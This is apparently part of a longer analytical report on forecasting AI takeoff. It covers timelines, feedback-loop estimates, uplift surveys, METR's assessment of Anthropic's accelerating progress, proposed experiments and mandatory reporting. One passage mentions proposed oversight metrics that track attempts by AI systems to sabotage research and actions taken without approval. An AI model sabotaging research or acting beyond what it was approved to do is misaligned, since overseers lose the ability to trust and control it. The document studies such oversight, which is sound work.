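AI Futures Project published the April revision in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo had written in December that he would expect an earlier date if benchmarks kept improving at their current pace or if AI revenue grew fourfold in 2026. He had also mentioned private information, which outsiders can't check, that suggested an earlier date. A comment on the update adds that a clear acceleration in METR's time horizons would shorten the forecast a lot, and that a solid trend in coding uplift would be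 even better evidence.

In August the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue to the model as further ways of estimating how far away an automated coder is. For uplift, the model extrapolates the amount by which the productivity multiplier exceeds 1. If AI makes coders 1.5 times as productive, this gain is 0.5, and doubling the gain makes them twice as productive. In the model the gain grows roughly exponentially until AI gets close to automating coding completely. Using several measures makes the forecast less dependent on time horizons, although researchers have few good measurements of uplift. In November the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

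Commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader asked how volatile the estimates are. Another recalled the writer Scott Alexander's verdict that Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of transformative AI got spending and chip prices about right but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. That complicated model had depended on one or two rough guesses. If the AI Futures Model does too, its estimates should swing widely whenever new data affect a crucial parameter.

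The forecasters expect another year of data to narrow their uncertainty on average, but they warn that it could widen if automation starts to look further away. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but frequent revision makes a test ambiguous unless each version remains on record with its parameters. The original scenario's predictions, for example, differ between the old model and the new one. A path fast enough for *AI 2027* has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026 in the old model, and about a year in the new one. A measured horizon of three months would therefore be ahead of schedule under the old model and far behind under the new one.

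METR may also be unable to measure horizons that long, because it has to build the tasks and pay skilled people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have nearly given up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether the trend was accelerating. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and thought that disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any one parameter. If an automated coder arrives in 2027, the first checkable part of the takeoff forecast will be the four months that *AI 2027* allowed between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher.

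## Measuring the feedback inside AI companies

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so researchers can measure part of the feedback loop before an automated coder exists. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public figures to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

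returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The first number is r from earlier sections. The other two are elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the software level A has the same effect. Since ECI behaves like a logarithm, they define capability as e^ECI, which makes the third number about 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). They set r to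 1, with A and research inputs both tripling each year.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With returns of 1, research effort has to double whenever A doubles, or percentage growth will slow. Doubling A adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5, compounded continuously). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

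For a rough estimate of the actual gain, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product is then 0.56, so the loop does not sustain itself.

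The fourfold figure came from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it isn't quite right to pair the uplift with the 16 points. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues give only the central case. The variants in this table follow from their condition by simple arithmetic.

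| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per ECI point | Product if A grows 3× a year | Product if A grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.5× | 6% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Ho's best guess for the disputed rate of algorithmic progress is tenfold growth. Using that rate raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, which reverses the conclusion for a fourfold uplift.

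The last column assumes that research inputs still triple each year, which may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI accounts for 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows about 3.6-fold. If A still only triples, r falls to 0.86 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

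The uplift figures also measure people's work, whereas research effort includes computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026) uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per ECI point. The product is then 0.31 if A triples each year and 0.65 if it grows tenfold. The reversal in the table therefore depends on treating a gain in human productivity as an equal gain in research effort.

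Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect if most of the gain came late, because it understates the recent gain per point. Suppose uplift went from 1× to 2× over the first 12 points and from 2× to 4× over the last four. Each of the last four points would then be worth 17%, above the 15% threshold. Something like this may have happened. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the total rise came in the last two of those quarters. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

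They also suggest estimating the same number from spending. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1% times the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. If a tenth of research spending goes on running AI, an ECI point therefore raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, far less than the 9% from the survey.

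No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. Either the survey greatly overstates uplift, or AI labour is worth far more than companies pay for it. The estimates of what an ECI point is worth may also be wrong, since they date from 2023 and combine two studies.

The spending method also gives a rough idea of what full automation might do. If running AI took up the entire research budget, each point would raise effort by the full 15% to 30%, and the product would be between about 1 and 2. If experiments still took up 45%, the product would be between 0.5 and 1.1, so the need for experiments could again be decisive.

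### How much faster people work

The only randomised trial among the uplift studies discussed here is METR's, from early 2025. It involved 16 experienced open-source developers, and METR randomly decided for each of their tasks whether they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so as a measurement of AI's usefulness the trial is now mainly of historical interest. It remains the best reason to distrust people's reports of their own uplift. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated in the same proportion, their reported fourfold uplift would really be a little under threefold, though nothing suggests that the proportion stays constant.

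METR has not been able to run the same kind of trial with recent models because, according to Kwa, developers now strongly prefer to work with AI. That preference suggests AI has become more useful, but without such trials, surveys are the main source of numbers. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

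METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little information about the level of risk, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

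Self-reports have since risen further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a productivity gain for one person isn't a gain of the same size for the company.

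### From lines of code to research

Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinion. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa calculates what eight times as much code might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

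This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If substitution is difficult (an elasticity of 0.5), an eightfold increase implies that coding became 23 times as fast and researchers moved most of their time to other tasks. If substitution is easy (an elasticity of 2), coding became only about five times as fast, but researchers now spend 83% of their time on it. Uplift is about 2.8× in the first case and 2.9× in the second. The difference is small partly by chance, because eight is close to e², where the effect of substitution cancels out.

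The quality of the code matters more. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8 brings uplift down to about 2×. People also write software they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool for visualising a project plan, and some of it adds little to research.

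Kwa's central estimate of the gain for researchers is 2.5×, although he notes that others at METR disagree and that only Claude checked his calculations. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 2.5× gain makes the whole research process about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the process would require a gain of about 3.5×.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on parts of the research process. In one recurring test, the model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world gains, because they depend heavily on how much the original code can be improved. The test also sets the model's goal in advance.

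A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in 129 cases where a human researcher had just taken a wrong turn. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result shows that Claude can often catch a mistake, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers overall.

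### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, which classifies its AI research and development by how much of the work AI does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

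The index measures shares of work, so converting it into uplift requires a model. In Davidson's model, automating 26% of research tasks multiplies output by 1.35 to 2.5, depending on how much the remaining tasks limit output. But the 26% of work that Claude does still needs supervision, which would lower the multiplier, and Claude also helps with most of the rest, which would raise it. Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

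The scale of use is an even weaker guide. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that researchers can't divide research into parallel pieces without limit, so each doubling of the number of agents may add less than the last. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of its research compute used by coding agents is also hard to interpret, because it started from a low base. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding agents must have used at most 1% six months earlier. The Next Web points out that a separate study of how people inside and outside OpenAI use its coding agent, Codex, has no data on whether the shift to agents improved quality or saved time overall.

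Epoch AI tried to measure output from outside the company. It asked three AI models to read the changes merged into Codex's public code and estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours' work | Days with at least 24 hours' work |
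|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise in 2026 is clear, but the 2% for the first quarter corresponds to only two days, and the estimate was still below 12 hours on three-quarters of days in the latest quarter. The three judges ranked the changes similarly but gave different estimates of their size. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The analysis therefore supports growing uplift in software engineering but provides little evidence about uplift in research.

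### Has progress become faster?

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd called an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible signal of this. Epoch AI had found that its index began to rise faster in early 2024, but that was about a year before Claude Code, so coding agents can't be the cause. Todd also considered later evidence, including one strong result on agentic tasks, but an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that result. He thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

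Time horizons have become less useful for this purpose. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, so faster improvement beyond that point would barely show. The earlier data are ambiguous. Anthropic says horizons now double every four months rather than every seven, and gives three of its own models as examples. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. On these figures, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. This doesn't show an acceleration, though three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown.

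Anthropic's own assessment changed during 2026. In April it described the effect of AI as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. That was compatible with Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift for researchers, which need not double the speed of the whole process. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more. A later document, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7×.

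On 5 November METR published an independent assessment after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3× to 3×. The benchmark trend alone gave 1.9×, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 2.8×. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

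The estimate was higher than Anthropic's 1.7× because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Those models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue this. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI rather than Epoch AI's. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

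METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR too.

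### Separating AI from everything else

Over the same period, Anthropic's spending on computing grew fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's grew threefold a year. Steady growth in spending can explain steady progress on the ECI, but only something that itself sped up can explain an acceleration. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. That leaves computing power for experiments, new staff, better data and AI itself as possible explanations.

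Kwa's figures show how easy it is to confuse these causes. If a company's research compute triples in a year, its research effort grows by a factor of about 1.6 under Greenblatt's rule. A 2.8-fold uplift for researchers multiplies it by about 1.8. Together they raise research effort almost threefold, and AI accounts for only a little over half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Better AI may also be partly responsible for the extra chips, since more capable models bring in revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues leave this slower economic loop out of their calibration, so a product below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration through the two loops together.

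The reported acceleration is also surprisingly large. Suppose that training compute grew fourfold a year throughout and that A tripled each year before October 2025, so that effective compute grew 12-fold a year before then. If the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, A would have to grow 28-fold a year, which is about three times its old growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Yet Kwa's estimate for mid-2026 implies that AI made research less than twice as fast. AI may have become much more useful by October, other inputs may have contributed more than METR thinks, or Anthropic's index may overstate the improvement.

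METR's finding could also be correct without the loop being self-sustaining. A product below 1 still amplifies the growth that companies get from hiring people and buying chips. Write P for the product, g_X for the growth rate of research effort from these outside inputs and g_T for the growth rate of training compute. With returns to research of 1, growth eventually settles at

growth rate of A = (g_X + P × g_T) / (1 − P)

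The table assumes that outside inputs would triple research effort each year and that training compute grows fourfold. It uses the values of P from the earlier variants.

| Product P | Eventual yearly gain in A | Overall pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 1× |
| 0.31 | 9× | 1.4× |
| 0.56 | 74× | 2.3× |
| 1 | No steady rate | Keeps accelerating |

METR's 1.9× falls between the second and third rows. In that range, progress would slow again if companies stopped adding people and chips. Growth would also take time to reach its new rate, so the pace could keep rising for a while even with P well below 1. P itself may be rising as AI takes over more of the work. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during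 the assessment.

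## Data and experiments that could estimate the parameters

Better data on some parameters would narrow the forecasts much more than better data on others. The table starts from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 25 months. Each row varies one quantity across the range of estimates in earlier sections and keeps the others fixed.

| Quantity | Range | Predicted time | Who could measure it |
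|---|---|---|---|
| Need for extra computing power | None to complete | 25 to 157 months | AI companies |
| Returns to research, r | 0.7 to 4 | 16 to 92 months | AI companies |
| Current growth of A | 3× to 10× a year | 20 to 42 months | AI companies |
| Initial speed-up from automation | 1× to 10× | 2.5 to 25 months | AI companies, and only partly in advance |
| Distance to superintelligence | 4 to 36 doublings | 15 to 35 months | Nobody yet |
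| λ, with r fixed | 0.3 to 1 | 19 to 31 months | AI companies or academic groups |

If research strictly requires computing power, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. The distance matters little here only because the acceleration exponent is positive. The parameters in the first two rows are the most urgent to estimate, because they determine whether progress accelerates at all.

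### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and, they think, feasibly share. The main ones are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company, how the company divides research spending among people, experiments and running AI models, and what fraction of technical advances AI produces.

They calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. How spending is split between people and experiments matters little, because both inputs have grown at similar rates. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If a third of the money goes to people and the rest to experiments, effort grows between 2.8- and 3.2-fold a year.

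The share spent on running AI matters much more, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. In the earlier example, where AI labour grows 100-fold in a year, a share of 5% gave an r of 0.86. A share of 1% would give 0.97, and 20% would give 0.61.

Figures for the computing power that went into each model since 2024 would help even more, because without them outsiders can't tell how much recent progress came from bigger training runs and how much from better software. The growth rate of A sets both the starting speed and r, so it affects the forecast twice. If research inputs triple each year and λ is 0.6, nine doublings take 68 months when A triples each year but 16 months when it grows tenfold a year.

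Companies would also have to measure efficiency at several scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency improves 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at frontier scale. For a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, the relevant rate is how fast software improves when training runs stop growing. A company could estimate this rate by training old and new designs at the same series of sizes, though the largest runs would be expensive.

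Even with complete accounts, the shortcut for estimating r may be unreliable, because it assumes steady growth, which a sudden rise in AI labour makes less likely. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns when growth is not steady as future work.

### Experiments on labour and computing power

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI and got values from 1.2 to 1.9. They think that theory and statistical analysis of existing records have already yielded most of what they can, so they recommend experiments. The table combines their proposals with those of Cunningham and colleagues.

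| Experiment | What it would estimate | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give teams random amounts of human labour and computing power | λ and σ | High | Few teams, and projects smaller than frontier research |
| Do the same with AI agents as the labour | σ for AI labour | Lower | Agents may run out of ideas where people would not |
| Ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both | λ and σ | Very low | The answers are guesses |
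| Give researchers more or less capable models at random | Response of research effort to capability | Moderate | Results date quickly |
| Train old and new algorithms on old and new data | Share of software progress due to data | Moderate | The share may differ at larger scale |
| Try improvements from small training runs in large ones | Whether experiments must grow with the frontier | Up to that of a frontier training run | Few organisations can afford it |

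The manager survey is meant to show whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the factors by which output grows when each is doubled separately should multiply to more than the factor for doubling both, and if they are complements, to less. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling only the researchers raises output by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. Few managers could estimate the effect of a hypothetical doubling precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

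A randomised trial that only doubled labour would have the same trouble. If the output of equally equipped teams typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, the trial would need roughly 500 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of telling those two values of σ apart. If it multiplied labour by ten instead, output would rise 4.3-fold under one value of σ and 1.8-fold under the other, and about six teams per group would be enough. Few companies would hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they could easily run ten times as many AI agents. This makes AI labour attractive for such trials, as long as the extra agents do useful work.

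The capability gap between the models compared also matters when testing how much a better model adds to research. At the threshold of 15% per ECI point, a model eight points better than another would make research about three times as productive, compared with twice as productive at the rough current estimate of 9%. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might agree to use an older model for a few weeks.

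Researchers couldn't learn much about β from any of these experiments unless it lasted long enough for improvements to get noticeably harder to find. Ho and Whitfill also warn that experiments can't make up for a misspecified model. For example, the standard equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel.

### What agents achieve for the same money

METR already compares human and AI research by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget with which the agent and a human researcher would each make the same progress. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

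METR estimated how much work went into improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who remembered spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%. It also had an AI judge estimate the work behind every record from its code. After METR scaled up the judge's figures to match the interviews, they came to about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

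METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the exact target.

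The result is sensitive to the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers the ranking of models more reliable than the dollar amounts, although even the ranking changes in the top row. The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed. The test also measures agents only when they work alone, and people working with agents might do much better than agents or people working alone.

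The data on human contributors also imply a β close to zero, because the human time needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If that held for AI research in general, full automation would lead to rapid acceleration, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. The judge is also unreliable on individual records, and estimated about 7 hours for one improvement when the contributor reported 40.

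### One-off gains and lasting acceleration

Agents usually start fast and then level off. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a human picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x and y the spending on humans and robots, and a and b the rates at which they find apples. The share left on the tree is

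h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−ax)

Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and works ten times as fast as the human, with a = 0.1 and b = 1.

| Spending | Picked by robot alone | Picked by human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The robot is twice as productive as the human at first, but another unit of spending brings only 7% more apples. The expenditure horizon is about 3.4 units. A sensible buyer would switch to the human much earlier, after 1.35 units, when each further unit starts to buy more from the human. Using the robot until then saves about 1.2 units of spending, roughly a third of its expenditure horizon.

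In the standard equation, more automated researchers speed up progress for as long as they work. In the apple-picking model, a new agent causes a jump, after which humans continue to make progress at their old percentage rate. Anyone who estimates an acceleration exponent from the months after a model's release could therefore mistake a one-off jump for a lasting speedup. Frequent releases would make this mistake hard to notice, because many small jumps look like a smooth rise.

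Running the same agent for longer would help tell the two apart. METR's starting record already included some improvements by AI, which probably shortened the measured horizons. The newer models still kept improving at a roughly steady rate per doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty don't rule out self-sustaining improvement. Each generation of agents may be able to make harder discoveries, and progress would accelerate if there were enough of them to make, but nobody knows how many there are. The simple model also assumes that human discoveries don't create new opportunities for agents, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge is unrealistic.

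### Metrics and mandatory reporting

Companies could collect some of the missing data routinely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. About half mainly concern human oversight, including metrics on attempts by AI systems to sabotage research and lists of actions the systems may take without approval. The table shows the metrics most relevant to takeoff models, with the paper's ratings.

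| Metric | Parameter it informs | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in computing power needed for a fixed score | Growth of A | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth of human effort | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power among activities | Growth of experiments and AI labour | Moderate to high | High |
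| Computing's share of research spending | Weight on computing power | High | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Remaining human tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Trials of humans, AI and mixed teams | Uplift | Moderate | Low to moderate |

How companies divide their computing power is the most important missing measurement. It is also the most sensitive, because it shows competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, with perhaps only industry totals published. Totals would protect the companies but could hide the most important case, in which one company begins to accelerate and the rest don't.

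The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies use their best models internally first, so automation could advance far before outsiders notice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, and recommends that governments consider requiring companies at the frontier of AI research ability to report standard indicators. A common standard would also make companies' figures comparable, which they often aren't now.

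Company reports on automation would have practical problems. A company that feared regulation could understate its automation, and outsiders would struggle to check. Time-tracking software would intrude on employees. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues add that AI might do nearly all research tasks while one remaining human task still limited overall progress. Automating that last task could speed up progress greatly but barely change the metrics. The reports would therefore be more useful for estimating parameters over several years than for warning of a sudden acceleration.

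Existing laws don't require developers to report most of these numbers. California's frontier AI law makes large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they can meet this requirement with a description alone. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also considers the EU's code of practice and New York's RAISE Act, and concludes that current rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify indicators.

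Companies have set their own thresholds. In early 2026, Anthropic's was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold was AI that helped as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Outsiders mostly can't see the baselines needed to check either threshold. METR found that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold, which uses the 2018–2024 baseline.

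### A test that a model could fail

With such data, forecasters could test a complete model instead of one parameter at a time. They would first publish its code, all its parameters, the probability of each outcome and the exact measure that will determine which one occurred. They could revise the model later, but they would keep the original on record and score it too.

They would then estimate the parameters from data up to a cut-off, such as the end of 2023, and predict the years after it. Predictions of future years should count for more than this backtest. Judges could score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which penalises both false confidence and very wide ranges. The judges should score growth rates as well as levels, since world population was still above von Foerster's curve when its growth rate had already fallen below the rate the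 curve implied.

The model would also have to predict better than a simple baseline, such as a straight line fitted to the logarithm of recent data. If a complicated model only matches the line, its accuracy is no evidence for its feedback loop.

The modellers should first check that their method works on artificial data. They would choose parameter values, use them to generate data with realistic errors, and see whether the method recovers the values. For example, suppose λ is really 0.6, A has been tripling every year, and research effort suddenly doubles. If each measurement of A is typically off by 20%, a year of data only narrows λ to between about 0.1 and 1.1. If the typical error is 5%, the range is about 0.5 to 0.7. Before paying for the experiment, companies could use this test to work out how precisely they need to measure A.

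Published work meets parts of this standard. Von Foerster's team published its constants in 1960, and others checked them against later data. Erdil and colleagues tested their Stockfish equation on held-out data and against a simpler rival, although they didn't choose the cut-off blind. Their refits to resampled economic data come close to a recovery test. Apparently nobody has published a full recovery test for a takeoff model.

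Davidson published his best guesses in 2023, so anyone can score the Full Takeoff Model against data from later years. *GATE* is harder to score because its paper gives conflicting defaults for some parameters. Too little automation has happened so far to test Kwa's model. The AI Futures Project has done the most to grade dated predictions, but it compares progress with its own scenario, not with a simple trend. It could add the trend comparison for 2026 without collecting new data.
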